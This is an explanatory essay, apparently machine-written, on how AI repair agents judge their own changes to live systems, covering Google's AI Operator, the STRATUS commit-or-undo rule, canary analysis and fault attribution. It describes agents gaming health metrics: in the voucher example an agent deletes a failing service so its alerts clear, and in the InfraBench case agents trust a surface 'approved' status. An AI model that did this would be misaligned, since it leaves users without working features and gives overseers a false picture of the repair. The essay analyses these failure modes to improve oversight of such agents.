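# Health metrics as the test for an AI agent's decision to undo its own changes

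## How an agent decides whether to keep or undo a change

Companies that run large online services have begun to give part of the repair work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to read data about a running system and issue commands to it. After each change, the agent has to decide whether to keep or undo it. It usually decides by reading the same monitoring data that human engineers would.

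*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator as the first responder to alerts in Google's live systems. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and picks a mitigation, which is an action meant to stop the harm to users whether or not it removes the cause. It then waits for a predefined period. If the alert clears, the loop ends. If the incident continues, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. The paper's description of this loop doesn't mention undoing the first mitigation before trying a second.

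AI Operator runs this loop without human approval for minor incidents, which is level 3 on Google's scale of autonomy. For critical operations, a human engineer must first accept the proposed mitigation, which is level 2. The agent passes an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the case lies outside its safe operating boundaries. At level 0 of the scale, people investigate, approve and act. Level 1 software investigates and suggests an action. Level 2 software also carries out the action once a person has approved the plan, and level 3 software needs no approval within specific, well-defined scenarios. Level 4 software would plan several steps for situations that no simple playbook covers, watch the effects of its actions, and roll back any that did harm.

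An agent moves up from level 2 by showing a high success rate against past incidents that human experts have labelled. A high success rate shows that the agent picks sensible actions. AI Operator stops work when an alert clears, but the success rate does not measure whether a cleared alert means that users are well served again.

### The basic terms, in a small web shop

AI Operator does the work of site reliability engineering, the branch of software engineering that keeps online services running. Google's *Introduction* to the field attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. It recommends releasing changes gradually, detecting problems quickly and rolling back safely.

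Suppose a small web shop sells bicycle parts from twenty servers. It handles 1,000 requests a minute, of which 0.2% normally fail, and a typical page takes 150 milliseconds to load. The failure rate and the loading time are health metrics, which are monitoring measurements that engineers use to judge how well a system is working. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends starting with four: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). The shop also keeps logs, which record individual events, such as a declined payment at 10:32. An alert is an automatic notice that a health metric has crossed a set limit, and the shop's owners have set one to go off when more than 2% of requests fail.

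Some metrics reflect the customer's experience more directly than others. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes a service level indicator as a carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of the service. The shop might use the share of checkout attempts that end in a confirmed order. Often the quantity that matters is hard to measure, so engineers use a proxy. For instance, they can measure response time at the server, but this misses the delay if a faulty script keeps the page unusable in the customer's browser long after the server has finished.

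Now the owners want to install new checkout code. In a staged release, they first install it on one server, called the canary, to catch any harm before the change spreads. If the new code fails 20% of its requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, the fault adds about one percentage point to the whole shop's failure rate. (Google's *Canarying Releases* uses the same figures.) The shop's alert has a limit of 2%, so it doesn't go off. Engineers therefore compare the canary with a control group of servers still running the old code.

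In a rollback, the owners reinstall the old version of the code because the new one looks bad. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) lists rollback in a closed set of standard mitigations, along with restarting, adding capacity and draining traffic away from a troubled part of the system. Committing any change means keeping it, and aborting means deciding to stop and undo it. The observation window, also called bake time or soak time, is the time between making the change and judging it.

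### Verdicts, truth and the cost of getting it wrong

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. For an agent that has just changed a live system, the oracle is the reading of health metrics at the end of the observation window. The paper contrasts test oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right but is available only in the most trivial cases. In the shop, the ground truth is whether the new checkout code made things better or worse for customers, whatever the metrics show.

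The two can disagree through a false alarm, which is a verdict of harm on a change that did none, or a miss, which is a verdict of health on a change that did harm. Barr and colleagues define two corresponding properties formally. Here *D(a)* means "the oracle accepts *a*" and *G(a)* means "*a* is truly acceptable". An oracle is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so it never produces a miss, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so it never produces a false alarm. Either property is easy to get alone, since an agent that aborts every change is sound and one that commits every change is complete. In general, no oracle has both. Their definition also allows an oracle to return no answer for some cases, but the agent must still commit or abort in those cases. For example, nobody may be buying bicycle parts at four in the morning, so the checkout metric would provide no evidence either way.

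*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term false acceptance for an error close to a miss, in which an evaluator passes software that would violate what its stakeholders want under some real condition. The paper traces such errors to two gaps, one between the written requirements and what people want, and the other between the test environment and the real world. Live metrics narrow the gap with the real world because they measure real traffic. They do much less for the gap in requirements, because the shop's metrics are themselves a written approximation of what customers care about, and the agent judges its changes by them.

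| | The agent commits | The agent aborts |
|---|---|---|
| The change is good | Right verdict. The cost is the wait. | False alarm. Users lose the improvement; if the change was a repair, the outage goes on. |
| The change is harmful | Miss. The harm continues until something else reveals it. | Right verdict. Users still bear the harm during the observation window and the undo. |

The number of failed requests depends on how many servers run the faulty code and for how long. If the shop installs the faulty checkout code on all twenty servers, 200 requests fail every minute. Even if the agent correctly aborts after ten minutes, 2,000 requests will have failed, compared with 100 on a single canary server. If the agent misses the fault for eight hours at the same traffic, 96,000 requests fail.

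A false alarm about a new feature often does less harm than a miss, since the owners lose a day and try again. But an agent in the middle of an outage is usually judging a repair, and aborting a good repair brings the outage back. The false alarm then does the same kind of harm as a miss. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas report that Google's engineers measure this harm in "Bad Customer Minutes". False alarms also do damage over time, and Google warns that noisy metrics can lead operators to ignore a canary process or switch it off. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that where many changes arrive in quick succession, going back to an old version can remove security patches unrelated to the problem.

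### Noticing, judging and finishing

In a loop like AI Operator's, the same signals reveal an incident, help to judge a change, and show when the agent should stop. A metric that is useful for one of these purposes can be a poor choice for another.

Google defines an alert as a notification for a human to read, and advises engineers to keep the noise very low because people who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them. Engineers therefore set alert limits with some slack. This is sensible for noticing incidents, but it means alerts can miss the harm a change does. For example, a change can raise the shop's failure rate from 0.2% to 1.5%, more than seven times as high, without setting off an alert. To judge a change, the agent needs to compare the metrics with those from before the change or from servers that did not receive it.

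An agent can decide whether to keep a change by comparing the system's health before and after it, but it needs an absolute standard to decide whether the repair is finished. If a mitigation cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the agent should commit it, even though a 10% failure rate is still a serious problem. The repair agent in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate tests for the two decisions. It commits a change if a severity score has not risen, but declares success only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and the system's components are healthy.

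Researchers set different standards for when a repair is finished. ITBench, an earlier set of test incidents for agents, counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). *Incident-Arena* counts a repair as successful only if it restores service, preserves unrelated behaviour and data, and still works after a restart.

A case in *InfraBench* (2026), another such test set, shows how much the standards can differ. It comes from a real incident at a high-throughput computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry and client traffic was blocked. Some agents stopped at a high-level status of "approved" without checking the keys behind it, and left the stale record in place. Stronger attempts restored both trust and data retrieval and passed 14 of 15 checks, but did not clear the marker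 for an open incident. The service was working again for users, but the operator still had an open incident. The agents that trusted the "approved" status made the worse mistake, because they did not check whether that summary matched the system's actual state.

### When the author of a change is also its judge

AI Operator diagnoses the problem, chooses the remedy and then uses the alert to decide whether it has finished. Google puts a separate layer between the agent and the systems it acts on to check each action for safety and follow it to completion, but the agent still decides whether to stop or look for another remedy.

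When an agent chooses the metric for judging its own repair, its errors in diagnosis and evaluation are connected. Suppose a shop's checkout is slow and an agent wrongly blames the database. It adds a cache to reduce the database load, sees the load fall, and commits the change. Because of the misdiagnosis, the agent made a useless repair and chose a metric that made the repair look good. An independent judge would have started from the customers' complaint and timed the checkout.

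Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe playbooks at Google, which are instructions generated for an agent during an incident. A playbook can contain both the command to run and the steps for verifying that it worked. Including the verification steps is better than leaving them out, but an error that leads to a bad plan can also lead to bad verification. In the tool they describe, a human engineer has to confirm the action before it runs, which guards against a bad command more than against a misreading of the result.

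For program code, Google already requires that the agent that writes the code be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the output, so that one agent's bias does not pass to the other (Papapanagiotou et al.). Krentsel and colleagues argue, however, that adding reviewers cannot eliminate the risk when all of them work from the same incomplete material. For example, two agents reading the same database graph would probably both approve the cache.

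Human engineers also judge their own repairs. With an agent at level 3, however, nobody has to review a change before it takes effect, and there may be no further checks once the alert clears.

### The argument for trusting the metrics

It is still reasonable to rely on health metrics, because they are quick and come from real traffic, and the ground truth is unavailable. But concluding that a change was good because the metrics look healthy, and assuming that a bad change can simply be undone, together rest on six premises.

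1. The change caused the movement in the metric. The shop's failure rate fell because the agent restarted a server, and would not have fallen anyway when the lunchtime rush ended.
2. The movement is not noise. At 1,000 requests a minute and a failure rate of 0.2%, the shop expects two failures a minute. If failures are independent of one another, chance alone will produce a minute with five or more about once every nineteen minutes.
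3. Any harm shows within the observation window. Code that slowly uses up a server's memory and crashes it after six hours will look fine after ten minutes.
4. Any harm shows in the metrics at all. A page that loads quickly, with a success code and the wrong price on it, leaves the usual error rate untouched. A fault that is present but does not show in the metrics being read is a masked fault.
5. Undoing the change restores the earlier state. Reinstalling the old checkout code has to deal with the orders that the new code has already written to the database.
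6. The agent cannot move the metric except by improving the system. Turning away the customers whose requests fail would also lower the failure rate. This is metric gaming: improving a metric by a route that does not improve what the metric stands for, whether or not anyone intends it.

The premises lead to different errors when they fail. Misattribution and noise can produce both false alarms and misses. Delayed harm, masked faults and metric gaming mostly produce misses, which are harder to discover because the agent has stopped looking. A failed undo leaves users with a broken shop even if the verdict was correct.

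The argument also needs all six premises to hold for the same change. If each held for 95% of changes, all six would hold together for between 70% and 95% of them, or about 74% if the failures were independent. They probably aren't independent, because a single wrong diagnosis can lead an agent both to credit its change with a recovery that was already under way and to watch a metric that doesn't reflect the remaining fault. A failed premise doesn't always lead to a bad outcome, since a metric can be right by luck.

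## The commit-or-undo rule and what it guarantees

Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM built STRATUS, which uses a fixed rule to decide whether to keep a change. They proved a guarantee about the rule under three assumptions. The guarantee is about the agent's own measure of the system's health, so it can hold even when users are worse off.

The idea of giving a language-model agent an undo function slightly predates STRATUS. In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that an agent act first and a person then inspect the result and reverse it if necessary. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed action before it runs. They also warned that evidence of a mistake may arrive only after further work has built on it. STRATUS replaces the person's inspection with a comparison of two numbers.

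STRATUS works on applications that run under Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and replaces an application's components across many machines. It has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure and records the state of the system at that moment. The diagnosis agent searches logs and other data for the faulty component and the cause. Neither can change the system. The mitigation agent plans a repair and issues the commands, and the undo agent reverses those commands if the repair turns out badly. Ordinary program code decides which agent runs next, so the order doesn't depend on a language model.

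### The severity score

Chen and colleagues describe the state of the system with a severity score, μ (the Greek letter mu). For a state *s*,

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| is the number of violated service-level agreements, and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines. A service-level agreement is a promise about how well a service will work, for example that 99.9% of requests will succeed. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ can be any positive numbers. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

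The mitigation agent works in transactions. A transaction is a series of commands that the agent keeps or undoes as a whole, and it has three steps:

1. Record the state of the system before the first command.
2. Run the commands in order.
3. Commit if the system has not crashed and μ(*after*) ≤ μ(*before*). Otherwise abort, and have the undo agent restore the recorded state.

The rule allows ties, so the agent also keeps a change that achieves nothing. The useless database cache from the bicycle shop would pass if it set off no new alert. This makes some sense, because a repair may need preparatory steps that don't help on their own. But useless changes can pile up over a long incident, and each one makes the system a little harder to understand.

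The weights matter when the counts move in opposite directions. Suppose a change clears three alerts but breaks one more service-level agreement. The agent commits it only if *w*₂ ≤ 3*w*₁. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how many alerts equal one broken agreement, probably long before the incident.

### The three assumptions

The first assumption is that only one agent at a time can change the system. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, which the mitigation agent holds throughout a transaction. If another agent could issue a command during the transaction, the final score would reflect the work of both, and undoing one agent's changes might damage the other's. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so a human engineer could still install a new release during a transaction.

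Chen and colleagues also assume faithful undo, meaning that the undo agent restores the recorded state exactly. This has to hold even after a total crash, since the agent must abort in that case too. To support this assumption, STRATUS rejects any action it cannot reverse, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps a stack of its actions, each stored with the state to restore, and undoes the most recent action first. In the paper's example, the agent deletes a running component and then modifies a service called "geo" twice. The undo agent reverses the second modification, then the first, and then restores the component. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult where an application's own data or outside systems are involved. Brown and Patterson had already found it hard to separate recoverable changes from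 unrecoverable ones in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, an earlier proposal for undo across whole systems.

Finally, STRATUS limits a transaction to *K* commands and sets *K* to 20. Chen and colleagues based this number on tests with AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents deal with faults planted in small emulated cloud systems. They ran the agents with limits of 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 steps per problem. With the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS's success rate rose from 0% at three steps to about 54% at ten, and the agents gained little beyond fifteen. The limit is therefore based on how many steps an agent needs to succeed rather than how much harm it can do in that many steps, and even one command can take a shop offline.

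### The proof

Chen and colleagues claim that every externally visible state has a severity of at most *b*, the severity when the detection agent first notices the failure. They call this guarantee *transactional no-regression*. A state is externally visible if agents can see it outside a running transaction.

The proof is by induction. It establishes the claim for the first visible state, and then shows that if the claim holds for one visible state it also holds for the next. The first state has severity *b* by definition. Now suppose that the current state *s* satisfies μ(*s*) ≤ *b*. There are three ways to reach the next visible state:

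- An agent reads some data. Reading doesn't change the system, so the severity is still μ(*s*), which is at most *b*.
- The mitigation agent completes a transaction and commits it. The rule allows this only if the new severity is at most μ(*s*), so it is also at most *b*.
- The mitigation agent completes a transaction and aborts it. By the assumption of faithful undo, the system returns to *s*, whose severity is at most *b*.

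The claim therefore holds for every visible state. The same reasoning also shows that each visible severity is no higher than the one before it, which is a slightly stronger result. For example, after a repair lowers the severity from 15 to 9, the agent can't commit a later transaction that ends at 12.

The proof only requires each transaction to end, so the limit of 20 commands hardly matters. The third case, however, depends entirely on faithful undo. If the undo leaves something behind, the severity can end up above *b*.

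The first case also depends on an assumption that Chen and colleagues don't include among their three. In their model, the system's state changes only when an agent issues a command that changes it. During a real outage, a fault can spread while the diagnosis agent is still reading logs, and the severity can climb from 15 to 25 before any agent has changed anything. The guarantee therefore covers only harm that STRATUS causes, in a system that nothing else is changing.

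Of the six premises, the proof relies on the first (the change caused the movement in the metric) and the fifth (undo restores the earlier state). It needs no premise about noise, delay, masked faults or metric gaming, because the claim is about measured severity, not users. Transactional no-regression also doesn't guarantee a repair, since an agent that does nothing satisfies it. Chen and colleagues argue that limiting the damage lets an agent attempt ambitious repairs, which gives it a better chance of finding one that works.

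### Harm during the attempt

The severity can rise a long way inside a transaction. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four repair plans:

| Repair plan | Severity during the transaction | Verdict | Severity other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a component | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| Upgrade with a bad image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |
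| Apply a single quick fix | 15 → *x* | Commit if *x* ≤ 15 | At most 15 |

An image is the packaged copy of a program that Kubernetes runs. In the third plan, the agent shuts down every running copy of a component, switches to a new image that turns out to be faulty, and starts three copies of it. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is higher than the starting value of 15, the agent aborts and undoes its changes, which returns the severity to 15. The other agents see a severity of 15 both before and after the transaction, but users experience everything that happens in between.

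Both successful multi-step plans raised the severity before lowering it. An agent that aborted as soon as severity rose would have abandoned them at 18 and 22, so that stricter rule would be the wrong fix. Judging only at the end lets the agent carry out repairs that need a brief interruption, but users also experience the disruption from attempts that fail.

The harm from repeated attempts can add up. Suppose every attempt to repair the bicycle shop takes it offline for four minutes. At 1,000 requests a minute, each attempt causes 4,000 failed requests. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, so ten failed attempts would cause 40,000 failed requests, and the visible severity would be 15 after each one. The proof would still be correct, because the guarantee limits the severity only at certain moments. The harm to users also depends on what happens between those moments and for how long.

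Some newer designs avoid part of this harm by holding actions back. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents that use software tools, delays an action's external effects until the agent has met the conditions for committing. This works well for actions like sending an email, which the agent can draft and check first. It is much less useful when the agent relies on live health metrics, because the metrics can't show the new code's effects until real requests reach it. The shop could still limit the damage by trying the repair on a canary.

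### A deleted service

An agent that follows the rule can also commit a harmful change even when undo works. Suppose the shop's gift-voucher service fails about half of its requests, and the shop has six alerts, three violated service-level agreements and one unhealthy machine. With all weights set to 1, the severity is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.

The agent now deletes the voucher service. Four alerts about that service clear because it no longer produces errors. The violation of the agreement on voucher speed also clears, because there are no more voucher requests to measure. That leaves two alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine, so the severity is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The agent commits the deletion because 5 is less than 10, even though customers who could use a voucher half the time now can't use one at all.

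Different weights wouldn't help. Two of the counts fell and the third stayed the same, so the severity falls for any positive weights. Requiring the change to be reversible wouldn't help either. STRATUS's safeguards block some deletions outright, such as deleting a whole namespace (a named group of components), but an agent could get the same result by reducing the number of running copies of the voucher service to zero. That change is easy to reverse, but the agent has no reason to reverse it.

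The deletion also makes a later repair harder. If the agent reinstalls the voucher service with a partial fix that handles most requests but still sets off two alerts, the severity rises from 5 to 7 and the agent aborts. Before the deletion, the same fix would have lowered the severity from 10 to 7, and the agent would have kept it. To bring vouchers back now, the agent would have to reinstall the service and repair it almost completely within one transaction.

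Even without a deletion, the score can miss a serious decline because it counts alerts and violations without measuring how bad each one is. If 3% of the shop's requests are failing, the alert with the 2% limit is already active. If a change then raises the failure rate to 30%, that alert stays active and the count may not rise, in which case the agent commits. At one point, Chen and colleagues describe the metric as continuous, but their formula gives a weighted count.

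One remedy is to require more than a lower score for a commit. Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent commits only if its work meets the task's conditions and preserves all "semantic invariants", statements about the system that must remain true. If one invariant were "customers can pay with a voucher", the agent would have to abort the deletion. *Cordon* makes the commit depend on the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy, so a shop could forbid agents to remove anything that customers use. Both approaches work only if someone has written down the right condition beforehand, and people tend to forget functions they have never seen disappear.

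*POLAR* (2026) raises a related objection, that people can audit STRATUS's rollback only after execution. *POLAR* instead checks a planned sequence of actions against the current state before any of them runs, though it doesn't simulate the complete result. This check might catch a plan to delete the voucher service, but it would be less likely to catch a new image whose faults appear only when customers use it.

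### Deciding when to stop

STRATUS decides whether the incident is over using its three separate checks on the alert, user requests and components, rather than the severity score. Chen and colleagues call these checks weak oracles because each gives only a partial view of the system's health. The mitigation agent stops only when all three pass.

Combining the checks catches some bad repairs. In one AIOpsLab problem, a component starts up with the wrong program file. When STRATUS first checked its work, every component was running normally, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. An agent that checked only the components would have stopped there. STRATUS continued, found and replaced the wrong file, and all 120 requests succeeded in the next check.

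Combining the checks helps less if they fail on the same repairs. Suppose each of the three checks wrongly passes 10% of bad repairs. If their errors are independent, all three pass a bad repair only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail on the same repairs, the figure is still 10%. Requiring all three can never pass more bad repairs than the best single check, but it can reject more good ones. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good repairs, the combination rejects between 5% and 15% of them, and each rejection leads the agent to make further changes to a system it has already repaired.

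All three checks would probably miss the loss of the voucher service. Its alert has cleared. The component check covers only components that exist, and the voucher service no longer does. The test requests succeed unless one of them tries to use a voucher. Once the agent has fixed the shop's other faults, it can pass every check with the voucher service still missing. The checks all make this error because each examines only what is left. A single test purchase with a voucher would be more useful here than several more checks on the remaining components.

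The checks also share a time limit. In a run that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the validation waits 15 seconds for the changes to take effect and then sends test requests for 10 seconds. Harm that takes an hour to develop would get past all three checks.

### Testing undo and retry

To test whether undo helps in practice, Chen and colleagues ran three versions of STRATUS on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems. One version undid a failed attempt before retrying, another retried without undoing anything, and the third made only one attempt.

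| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved one more problem than a single attempt but took far longer. Adding undo raised the total by another six. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that failed repairs damage the system further, so each new attempt starts from a worse state. The ability to start again also seems to account for STRATUS's lead over other agents. With the same model, AIOpsLab's own agent solved 46.2% of the problems, well below the full version of STRATUS but three times the rate of the single-attempt version.

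These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from Chen and colleagues' May 2025 version, which used a GPT-4o model from August 2024. The abstract in the conference proceedings repeats the main claim, that STRATUS is at least 1.5 times as successful as earlier agents. Undo may well still help with newer models, since Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, credit the same mechanism for the highest repair rate among the newer agents they tested.

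The exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction, because with only 13 problems, each one is worth almost eight percentage points. The result also depends on the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of zero for the main experiment. At the four higher temperatures they tried, the full version of STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the problems. On ITBench, the success rate was 50% with or without undo, largely because restarting components was often enough to clear the alerts.

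The experiment is also better evidence for undo than for the severity rule. The full version went back to the original state after an unsuccessful attempt, but under the written rule, the agent would keep an attempt that failed to solve the problem, as long as it hadn't raised the severity. The two policies therefore differ when a repair only partly works. To test the rule itself, Chen and colleagues would have needed another version of STRATUS with the same undo function and a different way of deciding when to use it.

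STRATUS's results also did not come from a busy live service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on reliability, found that the evidence for practices such as undoing an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Clark and colleagues add that AIOpsLab and similar benchmarks mostly plant a single fault in an otherwise healthy system. If the severity falls in such a test just after the agent issues a command, the command very probably caused it. In a shop with a lunchtime rush and other engineers at work, the same fall would be much weaker evidence that the command was the cause.

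## Telling the change's effect from everything else

If an agent only compares a health metric before and after its change, it attributes to the change the effects of everything else that happened in between, including shifts in traffic, broken machines and other engineers' releases.

At six o'clock one ordinary evening, the bicycle shop's agent corrects a spelling mistake in the page footer, which can't affect the shop's speed. By seven, traffic has doubled to 2,000 requests a minute because people are home from work, and the typical loading time has risen from 150 to 240 milliseconds. The agent finds that pages take 60% longer than before its change, so it puts the spelling mistake back. Pages stay slow. At half past eight it clears a cache of old product images, which has nothing to do with the slowdown. By ten most customers have gone, pages load in 150 milliseconds again, and the agent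 commits the cache clearing. It has wrongly concluded that the spelling correction slowed the pages and that clearing the cache sped them up, when traffic caused both the slowdown and the recovery. If the agent keeps notes on what works, it will probably clear the cache again the next day.

Google calls before-and-after evaluation risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in metrics. Customers behave differently on Sunday and Monday, for example, so comparing those days partly measures that difference. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Faults appeared on more than 200 groups of machines after an operating system update, but defective firmware was the cause, and the same faults had appeared before the update.

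The usual correction is to subtract whatever happened to machines that did not receive the change:

effect = (canary after − canary before) − (control after − control before)

Difference-in-differences estimates a change's effect by comparing how much the changed server slowed with how much the unchanged servers slowed. If the agent had corrected the footer on only one of the twenty servers, all twenty would have slowed by about 90 milliseconds between six and seven, and the estimated effect would have been close to zero.

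### How canary analysis works

Canary analysis applies this idea to a live service by comparing the canary with a control group over the same period. The canary has to be large enough and run long enough to be representative. It should also run at a busy time, since slow code often causes trouble only under heavy load. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips), which announces a canary analysis tool from Google and Netflix, gives the example of a canary that receives 1% of traffic and says a canary typically has three running copies of the program.

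The shop's other servers can be a poor control group for the canary because they may have been running for weeks. They have popular pages stored in memory, while a canary that started five minutes ago has to fetch everything from the database. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the open-source release tool Spinnaker, therefore recommends starting a second group at the same time as the canary. This group runs the old code, is the same size and gets the same kind and amount of traffic.

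The metrics should respond to the change and to little else. Processor time per request is a better metric than processor use across a whole machine, which a routine log clean-up can raise. Even "page not found" errors can mislead, since they rise when somebody posts a broken link on a popular forum. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, starting with those that best indicate problems users would notice. Each metric must also be measured over a period no longer than the canary. With a half-hour canary, a count of errors per hour would include errors from before the change.

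*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison. By 2018 the service, CAS, was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. CAS never alters the live system. A separate rollout tool installs the change, then sends CAS the lists of canary and control processes and the period to compare, which must contain at least five minutes of data. CAS fetches the metrics for both groups and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. The verdict is FAIL if any check fails, PASS if they all succeed, and NONE if CAS can't reach the data it needs. The rollout tool then continues, rolls back or alerts a person.

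The verdict concerns only whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. If both groups fail half of their requests, the canary passes. (Meta's health checks also compare a test group with a control group, according to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026).)

CAS learns from past releases, so if a check has usually failed for a program, CAS comes to treat the failure as normal and ignores it. Somebody who keeps retrying a dangerous release can therefore train CAS to accept it. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to shrink as engineers learned to investigate failures instead of blindly retrying. An agent that retries automatically, as STRATUS does up to nine times, could bring the risk back.

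### A fresh baseline and a test for chance

CloudKitchens, whose software processes live food orders, starts a new control group of servers for every release, as Dauginis and Chen describe in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. While the main group keeps running the old code, the system adds a canary group with the new code and a baseline group, the control, with the old code. Both new groups handle real orders immediately. The system compares the canary with the baseline, not with the main group. Because the canary and baseline started at the same moment, their memory use and caches should be similar unless the new code has changed them. The system rolls a release back soon after an important check fails, but waits longer before letting one go ahead.

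In the third quarter of 2025, this system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. Dauginis and Chen write that many of these releases could have affected customers, so the number of real incidents it prevented is lower and probably unknowable.

CloudKitchens originally used the Mann-Whitney U test to decide whether two groups differed by more than chance. The test compares every reading from the canary with every reading from the baseline and counts how often the canary's is higher. Suppose the bicycle shop records the typical loading time once a minute for five minutes:

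| Group | Loading time in milliseconds, in order of size |
|---|---|
| Canary | 168, 171, 176, 183, 190 |
| Baseline | 149, 152, 155, 160, 170 |

The canary is slower in 24 of the 25 pairs, the exception being 168 against 170. If the new code made no difference, the count would tend to be near 12 or 13. There are 252 ways to divide these ten readings into two groups of five, and only two of them give a count of 24 or more. Chance alone would therefore produce a count this high less than 1% of the time.

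The test uses only the order of the readings, so a single freak value can't dominate. If the slowest canary reading were 19,000 milliseconds instead of 190, the count would still be 24. The test also works when the readings don't follow a bell curve, which Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* gives as a reason its default judge uses it. In CloudKitchens' trials, the test produced fewer false alarms than the alternatives. The company later added Fisher's exact test, which suits proportions such as the share of requests that fail. If 9 of 400 requests fail on the canary and 1 of 400 on the baseline, Fisher's test gives a probability of about 1% that at least nine of the ten failures would occur on the canary by chance.

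Both tests can show that the groups differ, but they can't show that the change caused the difference unless the groups are otherwise well matched and separate from each other.

### When the control group misleads

Suppose the shop's new checkout code runs a query that locks the orders table in the only database. Every server must then wait for the database, including those running the old code. Loading times rise to 600 milliseconds on both the canary and the control group, so the canary passes. A simple comparison of loading times before and after the change would have shown the increase.

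*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases at Meta in which testing a change disrupted a shared service. Before releasing a change to its recommendation system, the company replays recorded requests to the old and new versions, both of which can call services that also handle live traffic. In one case, new ranking code sent malformed data to a prediction service, and the affected machines stopped serving requests until they restarted. In the other, replayed requests triggered an existing bug in a shared ranking service, which began to crash repeatedly. The crash records identified the failing service but not the experiment sending the requests.

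Meta records the caller's identity with each error in the shared service. If the malformed requests came from the new version, the error counts against the new version, even if the control group was affected just as much. This is a better way to assign blame than comparing the two groups, but it isn't always available. Over three months, about 81% of the cancellations by Meta's monitors came from a detector of crashes in the shared service, which can't establish that a particular experiment caused the crashes. The other 19% came from errors that Meta had matched to the experiment's own requests. The identity also becomes less reliable as a request passes through more services.

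Davidovič and Beyer instead suggest dividing the back end as well, so that one part serves only the canary and another only the control. A shop with one database can't do this, but it can at least follow Google's advice to set absolute limits alongside the comparison, so that a loading time of 600 milliseconds fails regardless of the control group's result.

Sometimes contamination makes a harmful change look better than the old version. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a release changed a data format so that only the new code could read the result. The canary raised the control group's error rate above its own. CloudKitchens now also tracks important operations from end to end, across all the services involved. This also helps when a release deletes a function by accident, since the deleted function has no canary metrics to compare.

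Unequal conditions can make the two sides differ even when the change has no effect. If a cycling club's very large orders all reach the canary, the new code will look slow. Meta matches the two sides by processor, operating system and region, and sends them identical requests in random order. This level of control is rare outside a replay system. In mobile networks, radio conditions vary from place to place, and *RANalyzer* (2026) warns that difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the resulting gap to the code. Copying live requests to the canary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Google notes that if the canary shares a cache with the live system, the duplicate requests inflate the share of answers that come from the cache, which spoils the measurement.

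The effects of overlapping changes are even harder to separate. If an agent installs new search code on five of twenty servers while an engineer installs new payment code on the same five, a comparison with the other fifteen can show that something did harm, but not which change did it. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. Microsoft could hardly do so across Azure, where Li and colleagues counted more than 300 rollouts a day and found that about 45% of machine clusters received several in a day.

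The Gandalf system uses the time and place of faults to work out which update caused them. Each fault counts as a vote against the components that engineers updated on that machine beforehand, with the most weight on recent updates. Similar faults from before an update count as evidence that the update isn't the cause. Gandalf then calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the update during the period in question, and stops blaming the update if the share is below 80%. If payment errors appear on fifteen of an online shop's servers and only three of those have the new search code, the search code is probably not the cause.

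Comparing locations as well as timing raised Gandalf's precision by 77% over timing alone. In 2018, it was correct 92.4% of the times it attributed faults to software on Azure's host machines. In one of its errors, a faulty update deleted a folder but caused no immediate problems. Faults appeared when a customer's later operating-system update tried to access the missing folder, and Gandalf attributed them to the later update.

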